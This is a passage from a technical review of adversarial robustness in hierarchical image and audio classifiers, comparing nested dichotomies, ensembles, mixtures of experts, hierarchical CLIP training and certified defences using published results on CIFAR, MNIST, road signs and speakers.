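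Suppose instead that an attacker can push 0.5% of inputs into each rival class, with no overlap. The balanced tree's nodes then fail on 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5% of inputs, and the chain's 15 nodes fail on 0.5% each. Both add up to 7.5%, so the shape makes no difference. Under this assumption, a longer path does harm only if the extra models' boundaries are closer to the inputs than necessary.

The nodes of a chain could do that because their two groups are unequal in size. If classes are equally common, the top node has 15 training examples of "the rest" for every example of the class it splits off. This lowers the log-odds of the single class by about ln 15, or 2.7, compared with a logistic regression trained on equal groups. An input of that class whose log-odds would have been 4 now has 1.3, so an attacker needs only a third of the perturbation to flip it. Inputs from the other classes become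 harder to flip by the same 2.7 in log-odds.

Balanced trees have a different problem, because they must divide the classes evenly even when no even division is easy to learn. In their paper on random-pair selection, Leathart and colleagues tested single trees with logistic regression at the nodes. On one dataset of handwritten digits, balanced trees were 82.2% accurate and fully random trees 87.1%. On a dataset of spoken vowels, the figures were 47.9% and 53.1%. Balanced trees did better on another set of digits, with 61.3% against 47.4%. The inputs in these tests were unperturbed, but the results show that shorter paths can come with worse decisions.

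Nodes near the bottom of any tree separate fewer classes, which may make them harder to fool. Chandrasekaran and colleagues restricted classifiers to subsets of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the average certified radius grew as the subsets shrank. If the scores stay the same, removing rival classes cannot reduce the leading class's margin. But a nested dichotomy trains a new model at each node, so the scores can change and the margin could shrink.

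How easily a node is fooled also depends on which classes it separates. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) reports targeted attacks between every pair of CIFAR-10 classes on flat networks. The attacks were harder when the target class was in a different broad category from the original class, especially on robustly trained networks. A top node that separates vehicles from animals should therefore be harder to flip than one that separates cats from dogs.

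Every tree has to separate cats from dogs somewhere, so putting that decision lower down does not remove the attacker's easiest option, but it does limit how wrong the resulting label can be. If the last node on the path decides between cat and dog, flipping its decision changes the label from cat to dog. Flipping the top node may get a cat labeled as a truck if that node puts cats in one group and dogs and trucks in the other.

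### Four ways to group the same clothes

Alkhouri and colleagues ran the only experiment here that varies the grouping and measures the effect of attacks. They used a label-mapped classifier, keeping one flat Fashion-MNIST network and changing only the table that assigns its ten classes to categories. One table grouped the classes by where on the body people wear the item, as in their main experiment. For the other three, they plotted the images in two dimensions with t-SNE, PCA and UMAP and grouped the classes by eye.

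| Grouping | Categories | Coarse-level attack: fooling ratio | Coarse-level attack: relative l2 size | Ordinary attack: fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body location | 5 | 88.5% | 16.17% | 41.95% |
| t-SNE | 5 | 83.15% | 16.08% | 49.63% |
| PCA | 5 | 78.26% | 15.55% | 54.99% |
| UMAP | 4 | 88.2% | 14.68% | 66.42% |

Both fooling ratios refer to the category. The ordinary attack is the momentum attack from the main experiment, with a relative size of 6.43% in every row.

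The ordinary attack ignores the table, so the rise from 42% under body location to 66% under the UMAP grouping comes from which mistakes count as coarse. The UMAP grouping puts T-shirts, pullovers and coats in one category, and shirts in another with dresses and shoes, so mistaking a T-shirt for a shirt is a coarse error. The number of categories does not explain the rise, because if the wrong class were chosen at random, fewer mistakes would cross categories under the UMAP grouping (71%) than under body location (80%).

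The safest grouping also depends on the attack. Body location held up best against the ordinary attack, but PCA held up best against the coarse-level attack, where body location was worst by a small margin. Alkhouri and colleagues also adjusted the coarse-level attack until its fooling ratio reached about 90% with each grouping. PCA and t-SNE then required larger perturbations than the other two groupings.

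The coarse-level figures come from only 100 images. Judging from the published ratios, the number of images in the right category fell from 96 to 11 with body location and from 92 to 20 with PCA, so the widest gap in the table depends on only a few images. For two separate samples of this size, a gap of ten points would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Both groupings were tested on the same images, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

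The PCA grouping puts bags with ankle boots, so confusing the two no longer counts as a coarse error, even though a user may well care about that mistake.

Alkhouri and colleagues suggest that designers could choose groupings to make hierarchical classifiers harder to fool. This is plausible for a lookup table, as long as the categories remain useful. However, every boundary between fine classes stayed fixed in this experiment, so the result provides little evidence about nested dichotomies, where regrouping the classes means training different node classifiers and therefore moves the boundaries.

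### Does the order of the decisions matter?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues claim that the order of the upper classifiers in a top-down tree affects accuracy but not robustness. If a system sorts road signs by shape and by location, for example, the final classifier chooses from the same signs whichever sort comes first. They treat the robustness radius as a property of that final classifier. That treatment is hard to reconcile with their own guarantee, which takes the minimum over all the classifiers, including the upper ones. Later in the paper, they call the ordering an open problem.

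The claim holds in two cases, provided the final classifiers stay the same. The first is when an attacker cannot flip any upper decision, so only the final classifier matters. The second is when an attacker can flip upper decisions but every input passes through the same fixed models. Their order is then irrelevant because the minimum of a set of radii does not depend on order.

Reordering a nested dichotomy generally violates these assumptions. A location model trains on all signs if it is at the top of the tree, but only on round signs if it is below the "round" branch, so the two models may have different decision boundaries.

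The earlier example on the plane, where the top node splits at x₁ = 0, shows the effect. To reverse the order, the top node has to separate A and C from B and D, which makes the exact boundary a step, at height 0 on the right and 0.3 on the left. A neural network could learn the step, and every radius would stay the same.

A logistic regression can only separate classes with a straight line. If that line is horizontal at height 0.15, the radius at (0.8, 0.5) falls from 0.5 to 0.35. At (−0.8, 0.5), which belongs to C, it rises from 0.2 to 0.35. The classifier now mislabels points of A between heights 0 and 0.15, so accuracy changes too. Order is irrelevant to robustness here only if the nodes are flexible enough to reproduce the same regions.

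### Averaging over random trees

Frank and Kramer's ensembles average the class probabilities of many random trees instead of using a single tree shape. There seems to be no published attack on such an ensemble either.

An attacker can change the averaged prediction without fooling most of the trees, as long as another class's average rises above that of the current class. Suppose each of twenty trees gives A 0.60 and B 0.30. If a perturbation makes six of them give A 0.05 and B 0.90 and doesn't affect the other fourteen, the average for B rises to 0.48 and the average for A falls to 0.435, so the prediction changes to B. With majority voting, the attacker would have needed to fool at least ten trees to force a tie.

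An ensemble gives little protection if its trees respond alike to the same perturbation, and they probably often will. Each tree separates dog from cat at one node, so a perturbation that makes a dog look more like a cat could affect every tree, wherever that node is. Some trees in an ensemble of twenty random trees over ten classes also almost certainly share a binary problem, because the trees have on average about 53 nodes in total that separate just two classes, and there are only 45 pairs of classes.

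Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, measured this kind of transfer. They trained 40 binary networks, each on a random division of the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, much like the top node of a random tree. They then computed targeted perturbations on an ordinary ten-class network and checked how often these changed the binary networks' answers when the true class and the target were in opposite groups. Perturbations towards "frog" transferred best, and many images were vulnerable to them. Shi and colleagues suggest that the networks learn a kind of frog detector whichever classes are grouped with frogs. An attacker facing many random trees could look for a target class that transfers similarly well.

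They propose hiding the random divisions from the attacker, like a cryptographic key. Their ensemble gives no answer if more than a share r of its M binary models disagree with the best-matching class. If the best perturbation towards a chosen class fails on a share δ of the models that separate it from the true class, their proof limits the chance of reaching that class to

exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²), provided δ/2 is greater than r

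With 100 models, r at 5% and δ at 50%, the limit is about 0.0003. If δ is only 10%, as it might be for an easy target, the formula no longer guarantees any protection. The proof also assumes a black-box attacker who submits all queries before seeing any answers. With white-box access, the divisions are no longer secret.

The closest evidence for white-box attacks comes from *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023), which compared two ways of combining sixteen networks on CIFAR-10. One averaged the probabilities from ordinary ten-class networks. The other used binary networks, each trained on a different division of the classes, and picked the class whose code best matched their outputs. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.031 of the brightness range.

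The averaged networks were more accurate than the binary networks on clean images (90.9% against 85.8%), but under the strongest attack their accuracy fell almost to zero, while the binary networks kept 26.4%. When groups of four binary networks shared most of their layers, accuracy under attack fell to 1.4%, so the protection depended heavily on training the networks separately. Using more networks did not help, as accuracy under attack was 23.6% with 64 separate ones. Philippon and Gagné think this is because their longer codes contained divisions that were more alike.

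An ensemble of nested dichotomies partly resembles both systems. Its nodes learn many different divisions of the classes, but it averages the trees' probabilities, and each tree lacks the redundancy of an error-correcting code. The result for shared layers suggests that building all the trees on one image network to save computation could make the ensemble easier to fool.

Choosing better trees may also make them more alike. Leathart and colleagues estimate that random-pair selection with logistic regression leaves about 7,000 possible trees for ten classes, out of 34 million. In their later paper on trying several splits per node, they suggest going back to a single random split for small groups of classes, so that the same subtrees don't appear in many members of the ensemble. They were concerned with accuracy, but repeated subtrees would also let an attacker cross the same boundary in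 several trees at once.

A designer could instead pick one tree at random for each query. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* examines random selection among flat networks and finds that the usual PGD tests, even when adapted to the ensemble, make it look safer than it is. An attack designed for random selection succeeded in cases where PGD had failed.

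## Does adversarial training of each decision make the whole system robust?

In a tree with top-down routing, an attacker only has to flip the weakest decision on the input's path, so an obvious defence is to adversarially train every model in the tree. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* tests a defence of this kind against its own worst-case attack, which tries every class outside the true category. The defence clearly helped on two small sets of classes but made almost no difference on CIFAR-100.

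### One coarse model and many fine ones

Ma and colleagues train one network to predict the coarse class and a separate network for each coarse class to choose among its fine classes. The coarse network trains on all the images, using only their coarse labels. Each fine network trains only on images from its own coarse class. They adversarially train each network separately, so all the networks can train in parallel.

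To classify an image x, the system gives each fine class y in category z the score

F_y(x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

and picks the highest. The first factor comes from the coarse network and the second from that category's fine network. This is the product rule on a two-level tree with more than two branches at most nodes. CIFAR-10 needs three networks and CIFAR-100 needs 21.

The table compares this hierarchy with flat networks trained with the same defence, either PGD adversarial training or TRADES. TRADES is a variant that also penalises the model when its outputs on the original and perturbed images differ. The attacks can change each pixel by up to 8/255. The 25-class set is a subset of CIFAR-100 with five categories of five classes.

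| Dataset and defence | Design | Fine accuracy, no attack | Coarse accuracy, no attack | Fine accuracy, untargeted PGD | Coarse accuracy, worst-case attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | Flat | 84.3% | 97.5% | 47.7% | 72.0% |
| | Hierarchy | 79.8% | 95.6% | 43.8% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | Flat | 79.7% | 95.7% | 48.9% | 79.8% |
| | Hierarchy | 77.8% | 94.5% | 46.8% | 81.2% |
| 25 classes, PGD | Flat | 62.0% | 86.1% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
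| | Hierarchy | 57.5% | 89.2% | 25.8% | 52.3% |
| 25 classes, TRADES | Flat | 59.3% | 84.2% | 28.4% | 48.0% |
| | Hierarchy | 55.4% | 85.0% | 32.8% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | Flat | 58.6% | 69.8% | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| | Hierarchy | 48.5% | 66.2% | 22.3% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | Flat | 57.1% | 67.7% | 26.7% | 28.8% |
| | Hierarchy | 46.6% | 62.5% | 22.0% | 28.9% |

(The 22.3% may really be 20.3%. The paper prints identical CIFAR-100 results for limits of 4/255 and 8/255 except in this one cell, so one column is probably a copy of the other.)

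The coarse-level gain is about ten points on the 25-class set, between 1.5 and 7.5 points on CIFAR-10, and close to zero on CIFAR-100. Ma and colleagues call the 0.4-point gain on CIFAR-100 significant, but they ran that attack on 1,000 images, so the gain is four images, and with TRADES it is one image.

The hierarchy also has drawbacks. Without an attack, it identifies the exact class less often in every comparison, by about ten points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who will accept any mistake can also fool it more easily.

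### Changing the category without fooling the coarse model

Under the product rule, both the coarse network and the fine networks affect the predicted category, so attacking the coarse network alone is not necessarily the best way to cause a coarse error. If the vehicle network gives "truck" a high enough probability for a photograph of a dog, the system can predict "truck" even though the coarse network gives animal a higher probability than vehicle.

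The coarse network has to be quite confident to rule this out. CIFAR-10 has six animals, so if the coarse network gives animal a probability p, the best animal scores at least p/6, and no vehicle can score more than 1 − p. So p must be above 6/7, or about 0.86, for the category to be safe whatever the fine networks do. With top-down routing, any p above one half would be enough.

Ma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by computing targeted perturbations from the coarse network alone and applying them to the whole system.

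| Training | Coarse accuracy, attack on the coarse network | Coarse accuracy, attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 3.30% |
| PGD | 29.96% | 24.40% |
| TRADES | 29.38% | 28.90% |

The attack on the whole system was stronger than the attack on the coarse network against both defended hierarchies, but it used 200 steps per target, while the attack on the coarse network used 20. With 20 steps, the attack on the whole system left 25.8% accuracy with PGD training and 29.2% with TRADES. The difference between the attacks is therefore probably real with PGD training, but too small to mean much with TRADES.

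The undefended hierarchy is an exception, since attacking the coarse network alone reduced the hierarchy's accuracy to zero. The attack on the whole system therefore left 3.3% of images correctly classified only because it failed to find perturbations that work. An evaluator needs to run both attacks and count an image as safe only if it survives both.

Top-down routing would stop the fine networks from affecting the category, so the coarse network would be the right target for a coarse-level attack. But if the coarse network chose the wrong category by a small margin, a confident fine network could no longer correct the mistake.

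### Would a small flat network do as well?

Extra parameters cannot explain the gain on CIFAR-10. The hierarchy uses three copies of ResNet10, a small image network with 4.9 million parameters, for a total of 14.7 million. The flat network used for comparison, ResNet34, has 21.3 million.

The choice of network could explain much of the hierarchy's 7.5-point gain over the flat ResNet34, though. In an appendix about loss functions, Ma and colleagues also used PGD to train a single flat ResNet10, the same type of network as the hierarchy's parts. Its coarse accuracy under the worst-case attack was 77.4%, which is 5.4 points better than the much larger ResNet34 and only 2.1 points behind the hierarchy.

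The small flat network has lower fine accuracy than the hierarchy under untargeted PGD (39.7% against 43.8%), but the hierarchy has three times as many parameters. Isolating the effect of the hierarchy would require comparing it with a flat network of the same type and about the same total size.

Ma and colleagues state that the flat network is also the larger one on the 25-class set, but by their own parameter counts it is smaller. The hierarchy's six copies of ResNet10 have 29.4 million parameters in total, while the flat ResNet50 has 25.6 million. That difference is probably too small to account for a ten-point gain, but the type of network could again matter. On CIFAR-100, the hierarchy has about 103 million parameters, four times as many as the flat network, and still gains almost nothing.

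Two less compute-intensive ways of protecting the category in a flat network did not work. The first was to train on targeted attacks towards random classes outside the true category. On CIFAR-100, this raised coarse accuracy under untargeted PGD from 37.8% to 41.3%, but lowered it under the worst-case attack from 24.0% to 21.0%.

The other was to add a second loss term for the total probability of the true category. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet10, coarse accuracy rose from 84.1% to 87.4% under untargeted PGD but fell from 77.4% to 22.3% under the worst-case attack. Part of the problem may be that the added term rewards a high total for the category, while the flat network's prediction depends only on the single highest score.

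### What coarse labels leave out

A network trained only on coarse labels may be easier to fool than one that first learns the exact classes. *Feature Averaging* (2024) compares networks trained on ten labels with networks trained on two, testing both on separating odd from even digits and on a two-way split of CIFAR-10. To get a two-way answer from a ten-label network, the experimenters added its raw scores for the five classes on one side and subtracted those for the other five. The ten-label networks were more accurate under l2 PGD attacks on both datasets, and the paper gives a theoretical argument for why more detailed labels help.

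*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) reports a similar benefit on inputs that haven't been attacked. Its networks separate coarse classes better when they are trained on fine labels and their fine-class probabilities are added up to give a coarse prediction.

Nested dichotomies are especially vulnerable to this problem because every node classifier trains on two labels, even if each label covers hundreds of classes. A designer could train the top node on all the individual classes and add up the probabilities on each side, but that would lose much of the simplicity of a binary node. The size of any benefit for a nested dichotomy is also unknown, because the experiments in *Feature Averaging* compare label sets, not trees.

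Adversarial training of a flat network already separates the categories to some extent. In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, untargeted PGD almost never made an adversarially trained network confuse animals with vehicles on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack causes this error more often, as the 72.0% for the flat ResNet34 shows, but a hierarchy still has less room to improve on an adversarially trained flat network than on an undefended one.

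### Training the parts or the whole

Training each network separately is convenient, but an attacker applies one perturbation to the whole system. The alternative is to compute each training perturbation against the final answer. Under the product rule, the log-loss of the system on an image is the sum of the coarse network's loss and the loss of the true category's fine network. For a perturbation δ within the permitted size,

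max over δ of [L_coarse + L_fine] ≤ max over δ of L_coarse + max over δ of L_fine

Training against the final answer tries to reduce the left side, while separate training tries to reduce the right side. Separate training is therefore more cautious, because it prepares each network for its own worst perturbation, even if no single perturbation is the worst for both. That caution suits top-down routing, where an attacker can use the whole perturbation to flip one decision.

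Neither method addresses the vehicle network's effect on a photograph of a dog. The log-loss for "dog" contains no term from the vehicle network, so a training step on this photograph leaves that network unchanged. A loss that compares the dog's score with the highest rival score would include the vehicle network whenever that rival was a vehicle. Adding an "others" class to each fine network would also let it train on images from outside its own classes.

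Ma and colleagues only trained the decisions separately, so evidence about training the whole system together comes from other designs. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) compared the two methods in *Strength in Numbers*, using flat CIFAR-10 networks whose probabilities are averaged. They measured accuracy after 500 steps of PGD, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

| System | Accuracy under attack |
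|---|---|
| One network | 44% |
| One network with about twice the parameters | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained as one system | 52% |

Two separately trained networks did no better than one large network, while training the pair as one system added five points. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* found that picking at random among eight separately trained networks improved robustness by less than three points over a single one.

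The advantage of joint training depends on attacking the combined answer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) points out that if networks share no parameters, minimising the sum of their individual losses is equivalent to training them separately. *Learning from Peers* (2025) avoids this by keeping each network's own loss but training it on images perturbed to fool the average of all the networks.

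These results may not carry over to a top-down tree, where no other node can compensate for a weak node on the path. In an ensemble, averaging lets one network compensate for another. When Grefenstette and colleagues attacked the four members of their best ensemble one at a time, the members' accuracies were between 23.7% and 43.9%, although the whole ensemble kept 49.7%.

### When a router chooses the model

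A mixture of experts is closer to a top-down tree, because small models called routers decide which parts of the network, called experts, process each input. But the experts do not correspond to groups of classes, so an input sent to the wrong expert can still get the right answer. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied how to train such a system against attacks that can mislead a router or fool the experts it selects.

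Adversarially training only the routers of a CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 0% to 37.6%, but a small ordinary network, about the size of one route through the larger one, reached 47.7%. Protecting the routing decisions alone was not enough, because the attack still caused wrong answers on more than half of the 76.3% of test images whose route it failed to change.

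For about 6% of the images, the attack changed the route but the answer remained correct. This cannot happen in a top-down tree with one leaf per class.

Training the experts as well improved the overall result but made the routers easier to attack successfully, probably because routers in later layers take their input from experts in earlier layers, and training the experts changes that input. Chen and colleagues got better results by updating the routers and the experts in turn, keeping one fixed while updating the other and using new perturbations against the whole system each time.

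| System, CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size ordinary network | 50.1% | 44.7% |
| Small ordinary network | 48.1% | 42.2% |
| Mixture, all parts updated together | 45.6% | 40.4% |
| Mixture, alternating updates | 51.8% | 45.1% |

Alternating updates beat simultaneous ones by about six points under PGD and five under AutoAttack, the stronger test. With alternating updates, the mixture's advantage over the full-size ordinary network shrinks to 0.4 points under AutoAttack. The mixture also needs less than a third of that network's computation per image.

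*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) also finds that adversarial training on the overall output can leave some experts vulnerable. The experts were the weakest components in its tests, and it proposes training them specifically for robustness.

In a top-down tree whose nodes are entirely separate networks, updating one node cannot make another easier to fool. This could happen if the nodes share layers to save computation, and alternating updates would then be worth trying.

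### Broad categories first

A hierarchy can also guide the training of a single network, even if the finished system doesn't use it. Jeanneret and colleagues first train a flat network to distinguish the three kingdoms in their species photographs. They then move down the biological tree one level at a time until the network predicts all 1,010 species. The final stage takes 65% of the training steps.

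When training moves to a new level, each new class starts with a copy of its parent's output weights. Species from the same genus therefore begin with identical scores, and further adversarial training has to separate them. At test time, the trained model is an ordinary flat classifier with no routing.

Jeanneret and colleagues report that, on average across their attacks, this curriculum raised accuracy by 1.85 points and lowered the severity of mistakes by 0.17 on their scale from 1 to 7. Accuracy under attack remained low. Each row below shows results for networks trained and tested with the same perturbation limit and attacked with 50 steps of ordinary PGD.

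| Limit per pixel | No attack, without curriculum | No attack, with curriculum | PGD, without curriculum | PGD, with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.40% | 32.84% | 12.33% | 13.36% |
| 6/255 | 24.87% | 27.19% | 7.13% | 8.32% |
| 8/255 | 19.65% | 23.29% | 4.31% | 6.07% |

The curriculum improved accuracy more on unperturbed images than on perturbed ones. A network that classifies more unperturbed images correctly will usually also classify more correctly under attack, even if it is no better at resisting perturbations. At 4/255, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack rose only from 39.3% to 40.7%. If that share had not changed, the curriculum would still have produced a little over half of its accuracy gain under attack.

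The two networks in each row also used different training settings, because Jeanneret and colleagues chose the best settings for each method. In a test with identical settings, the curriculum raised accuracy from 29.64% to 34.11% without an attack and from 11.07% to 12.15% under PGD. The gain under PGD came entirely from the higher accuracy without an attack, since the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack fell from 37.3% to 35.6%.

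The length of the stages matters too. Giving every level equal time left 10.52% accuracy under PGD, less than training without a curriculum.

The drop in severity has a similar explanation, because the published averages include images that the network misclassified before any attack, and the curriculum made those mistakes milder, by 0.17 at 4/255. When those images are excluded using figures from the supplement by Jeanneret and colleagues, the attack on the order of a species (NHA at height 3) causes new mistakes with an average severity of about 4.3, with or without the curriculum. For the attack on the kingdom, the average is about 4.7 with the curriculum and 4.6 without it, a difference within rounding error. The curriculum seems to produce a better classifier that makes milder mistakes on ordinary images, but it doesn't make the mistakes caused by these attacks less severe.

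### One perturbation for every level

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, apply adversarial training at several levels of a hierarchy together. They use CLIP, which converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings and labels an image with the class description whose embedding is closest to the image's. CLIP can compare a photograph directly with the names of exact classes or broader ones, so it can act as a flat classifier at any level.

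Existing defences for CLIP train on perturbations against the fine classes only. Dong and colleagues report that the resulting robustness does not carry over well to coarse classes. Their remedy compares each image with the names at every level from the exact class upwards. It then adds up the losses, giving broader levels less weight, and computes one perturbation that increases the total.

They also place the embeddings in hyperbolic space, where the room grows rapidly with distance from the centre, as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. Broad categories lie near the centre and exact classes near the edge. They represent a category such as "canine" by averaging the embeddings of images of its members.

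The table gives average accuracy with and without AutoAttack, which can change each pixel by up to 1/255.

| Training | Fine, no attack | Fine, attack | Coarse, no attack | Coarse, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine classes only | 52.6% | 37.6% | 61.8% | 47.2% |
| Every level, ordinary space | 53.2% | 38.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% |
| Every level, hyperbolic space | 62.1% | 42.7% | 71.7% | 57.1% |

Training at every level clearly helps with coarse classes, and most of that gain does not require hyperbolic space. But with training on fine classes only, accuracy under attack was still 76% of ordinary accuracy for coarse classes, compared with 71% for fine ones, so it is too strong to say that robustness fails to carry over. The full method raises the coarse figure to only 80%, so much of its ten-point gain under attack comes from higher ordinary accuracy on coarse classes.

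Over 15 datasets, the method averaged 44.3% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier defence and 7.2% for CLIP with no defence. Using five different hierarchies over the same classes raised this to 45.4%. These perturbations were an eighth of the size used in the CIFAR-10 tests. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255, accuracy fell to 9.9%. Training with perturbations that large raised it to 19.0%.

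Dong and colleagues also compared ways of computing the training perturbations. Using a separate perturbation for each level gave an average accuracy of 42.4% under PGD and took 154 minutes per pass through the training data. Using one perturbation against all the levels gave 44.3% and took 73 minutes per pass. Attacking the combined loss worked better here, as it did for the averaged networks. In both cases, the parts trained together contribute to a shared result, whereas a top-down tree can fail at any single node.

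### Settling for the broad category

Another defence uses the hierarchy to give a less specific answer when the exact class is too uncertain. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applies this to segmentation, where a flat model labels every pixel of an image. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the image and certifies a pixel's label if one class comes up often enough, and otherwise gives no answer.

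Suppose the required share is 75%, and a pixel is classified as "person" in 55% of the copies, "rider" in 40% and something else in 5%. Neither class reaches the threshold, but together they account for 95%, so the system can certify "human" instead. (A real certificate also allows for sampling error.) This guarantees a less specific answer without making the underlying model more robust. A fair comparison with ordinary certification therefore has to penalize the lost detail, as the paper's evaluation does.

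## Can the upper decisions be protected by limiting what the attacker can change?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues try to base the first decision on something the attacker can't change, whereas adversarial training prepares each decision for changes the attacker can make. In their top-down tree for road signs, the root model identifies the sign's shape using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and the models below it use the camera image. Stickers on a stop sign change the image but not the sign's outline, so the first decision should stay the same. If it does, the attacker can only change the answer to another sign of the same shape.

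### Features out of reach

An appendix to their paper illustrates the idea with a task that has two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has many features, each equal to the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One feature reveals little about the label, but the average of a thousand gives the right answer almost every time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η can reverse the sign of the average, which makes the classifier wrong almost every time.

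Suppose the attacker cannot change k of the features. A classifier that averages only those k is right with probability Φ(η√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, whatever the attacker does to the other features. With η = 0.3 and k = 100, this is Φ(3), or 99.9%. If the attacker controls the other 900 features, a classifier that averages all 1,000 still fails almost every time.

The protection comes from ignoring the features that the attacker controls, which a flat classifier could also do. A tree helps when the features the attacker can't change determine only part of the answer. For example, lidar gives the shape of a speed-limit sign but not the number on it, so the final decision needs the camera. In a flat network that uses both inputs, a perturbed image might outweigh the lidar, but it can't affect the root's decision in a tree whose root uses only lidar.

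### Fewer labels, wider margins

If the root's decision holds, the leaf model, which picks the final class, has fewer rivals to rule out. Write α(x)_c for the score of the predicted class c, and L for the set of its rivals. The margin is

H(x, L) = α(x)_c − max over l in L of α(x)_l

Removing classes from L cannot raise the maximum, so the margin never shrinks. For example, suppose a flat network gives a photograph of a 30 km/h sign 0.50 for "30", 0.30 for "yield", 0.15 for "50" and 0.05 for a triangular warning sign, so the margin is 0.20. Once the root classifies the sign as round, the only remaining rival is "50", and the margin rises to 0.35. If "50" had already been the runner-up, removing the other signs would not have changed the margin.

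The argument requires the leaf to keep the flat network's scores. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this renormalisation, because they discard the other groups' scores and rescale the rest to add up to one. The alternative is to train a new network on round signs alone. That network may give "50" a higher score than the old one did, so the margin can shrink. In their tests on individual round signs, the certified radius grew almost sevenfold for some signs with renormalisation and about twentyfold for some with retraining. Most gains were small, though, and retraining reduced the radius for many signs. They therefore used renormalisation for road signs.

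There is a further complication with certificates. These experiments use randomized smoothing, which gives a certified radius of

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the shares of noisy copies on which the network predicts the leading class and the runner-up. Suppose the four numbers in the example are such shares. The flat network's radius is then 0.26σ. What happens after the root rules out "yield" and the warning sign depends on how the leaf drops them:

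- If it ignores those two shares and leaves the others alone, the radius is 0.52σ, which is valid.
- If it rescales the remaining shares to 0.77 and 0.23, the formula gives 0.74σ. This is too high, since there are networks with the same original shares for which a shift of 0.6σ puts "50" ahead.
- If it makes the network choose between "30" and "50" on every noisy copy, the result is valid but can be smaller. Suppose all the "yield" copies go to "50" and all the warning-sign copies go to "30". The shares become 0.55 and 0.45, and the radius falls to 0.13σ.

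So having fewer labels is always safe for plain scores, but not for every way of computing a smoothed certificate.

### Digits and small photographs

Chandrasekaran and colleagues first tested hierarchies on two standard datasets, without a second sensor. They adversarially trained a root classifier to choose between two groups, then trained a separate model for each group. For MNIST's handwritten digits, they clustered a network's internal representations, which put 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 in one group and 1, 4, 7 and 9 in the other. For CIFAR-10, the groups were living and non-living things.

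Their main attack runs PGD on the root and, if that fails, on the leaf model. They also tested an attacker limited to targeting one model in the hierarchy.

| Dataset | Design | No attack | Root and leaves attacked | One model attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Flat | 98.79% | 87.13% | – |
| | Hierarchy | 97.51% | 84.72% | 90.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flat | 83.68% | 38.77% | – |
| | Hierarchy | 85.37% | 45.46% | 59.11% |

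Under attack, the hierarchy was 2.41 points less accurate than the flat network on MNIST and 6.69 points more accurate on CIFAR-10. Both differences depend on the choice of flat network. For CIFAR-10, the paper also quotes a published result of 44.72% for a flat network with the same fast form of adversarial training, only 0.74 points below the hierarchy. For MNIST, an appendix gives the flat network's accuracy under attack as 82.35% instead of 87.13%, which would put the hierarchy 2.37 points ahead.

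The MNIST attack may also have been weaker than its stated limit allowed. The limit was 0.47 of the brightness range per pixel, but the attack took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.40 unless it started from a random point.

On CIFAR-10, a root that never made a mistake would have raised the hierarchy's accuracy under attack from 45.46% to about 52%. Under attack, the leaf model for living things classified 40.78% of its images correctly, and the one for non-living things 69.04%. Six of the ten classes are living things, so the weighted average is 52.1%. Most of the remaining errors come from confusing one animal with another, which protecting the root would not prevent.

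In a separate test on CIFAR-10, retraining the leaf models with randomized smoothing raised the average certified radius by 7% to 8% at the lowest noise level. At the highest, the gain was 22% for non-living things and 15% for living ones. Retraining usually helped, although the margin argument does not guarantee an improvement. The root in this test had adversarial training but no certificate.

### Road signs and speakers

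The road-sign experiment used photographs of 43 kinds of German sign. For the lidar data, Chandrasekaran and colleagues spent about 40 hours cropping and labelling signs in recordings from a car in Karlsruhe, which gave them 3,138 signs with matching lidar measurements. The root classifier sorts signs into five shapes and classified 98.01% of its test set correctly.

They also built a system that recognizes 1,172 speakers from three-second recordings. Its root predicts whether the speaker is male or female, and the leaf identifies the person. The table gives the average certified radius and the certified accuracy at the lowest and highest noise levels.

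| Group | Noise σ | Radius, flat | Radius, hierarchy | Certified accuracy, flat | Certified accuracy, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round signs | 0.25 | 1.083 | 1.090 | 77.74% | 79.25% |
| Round signs | 1.0 | 2.327 | 2.400 | 31.69% | 35.47% |
| Triangular signs | 0.25 | 1.107 | 1.127 | 71.60% | 76.45% |
| Triangular signs | 1.0 | 2.223 | 2.233 | 20.41% | 32.78% |
| Female speakers | 0.025 | 0.123 | 0.255 | 88.80% | 89.62% |
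| Female speakers | 0.1 | 0.261 | 0.569 | 24.79% | 24.96% |
| Male speakers | 0.025 | 0.135 | 0.259 | 92.67% | 92.65% |
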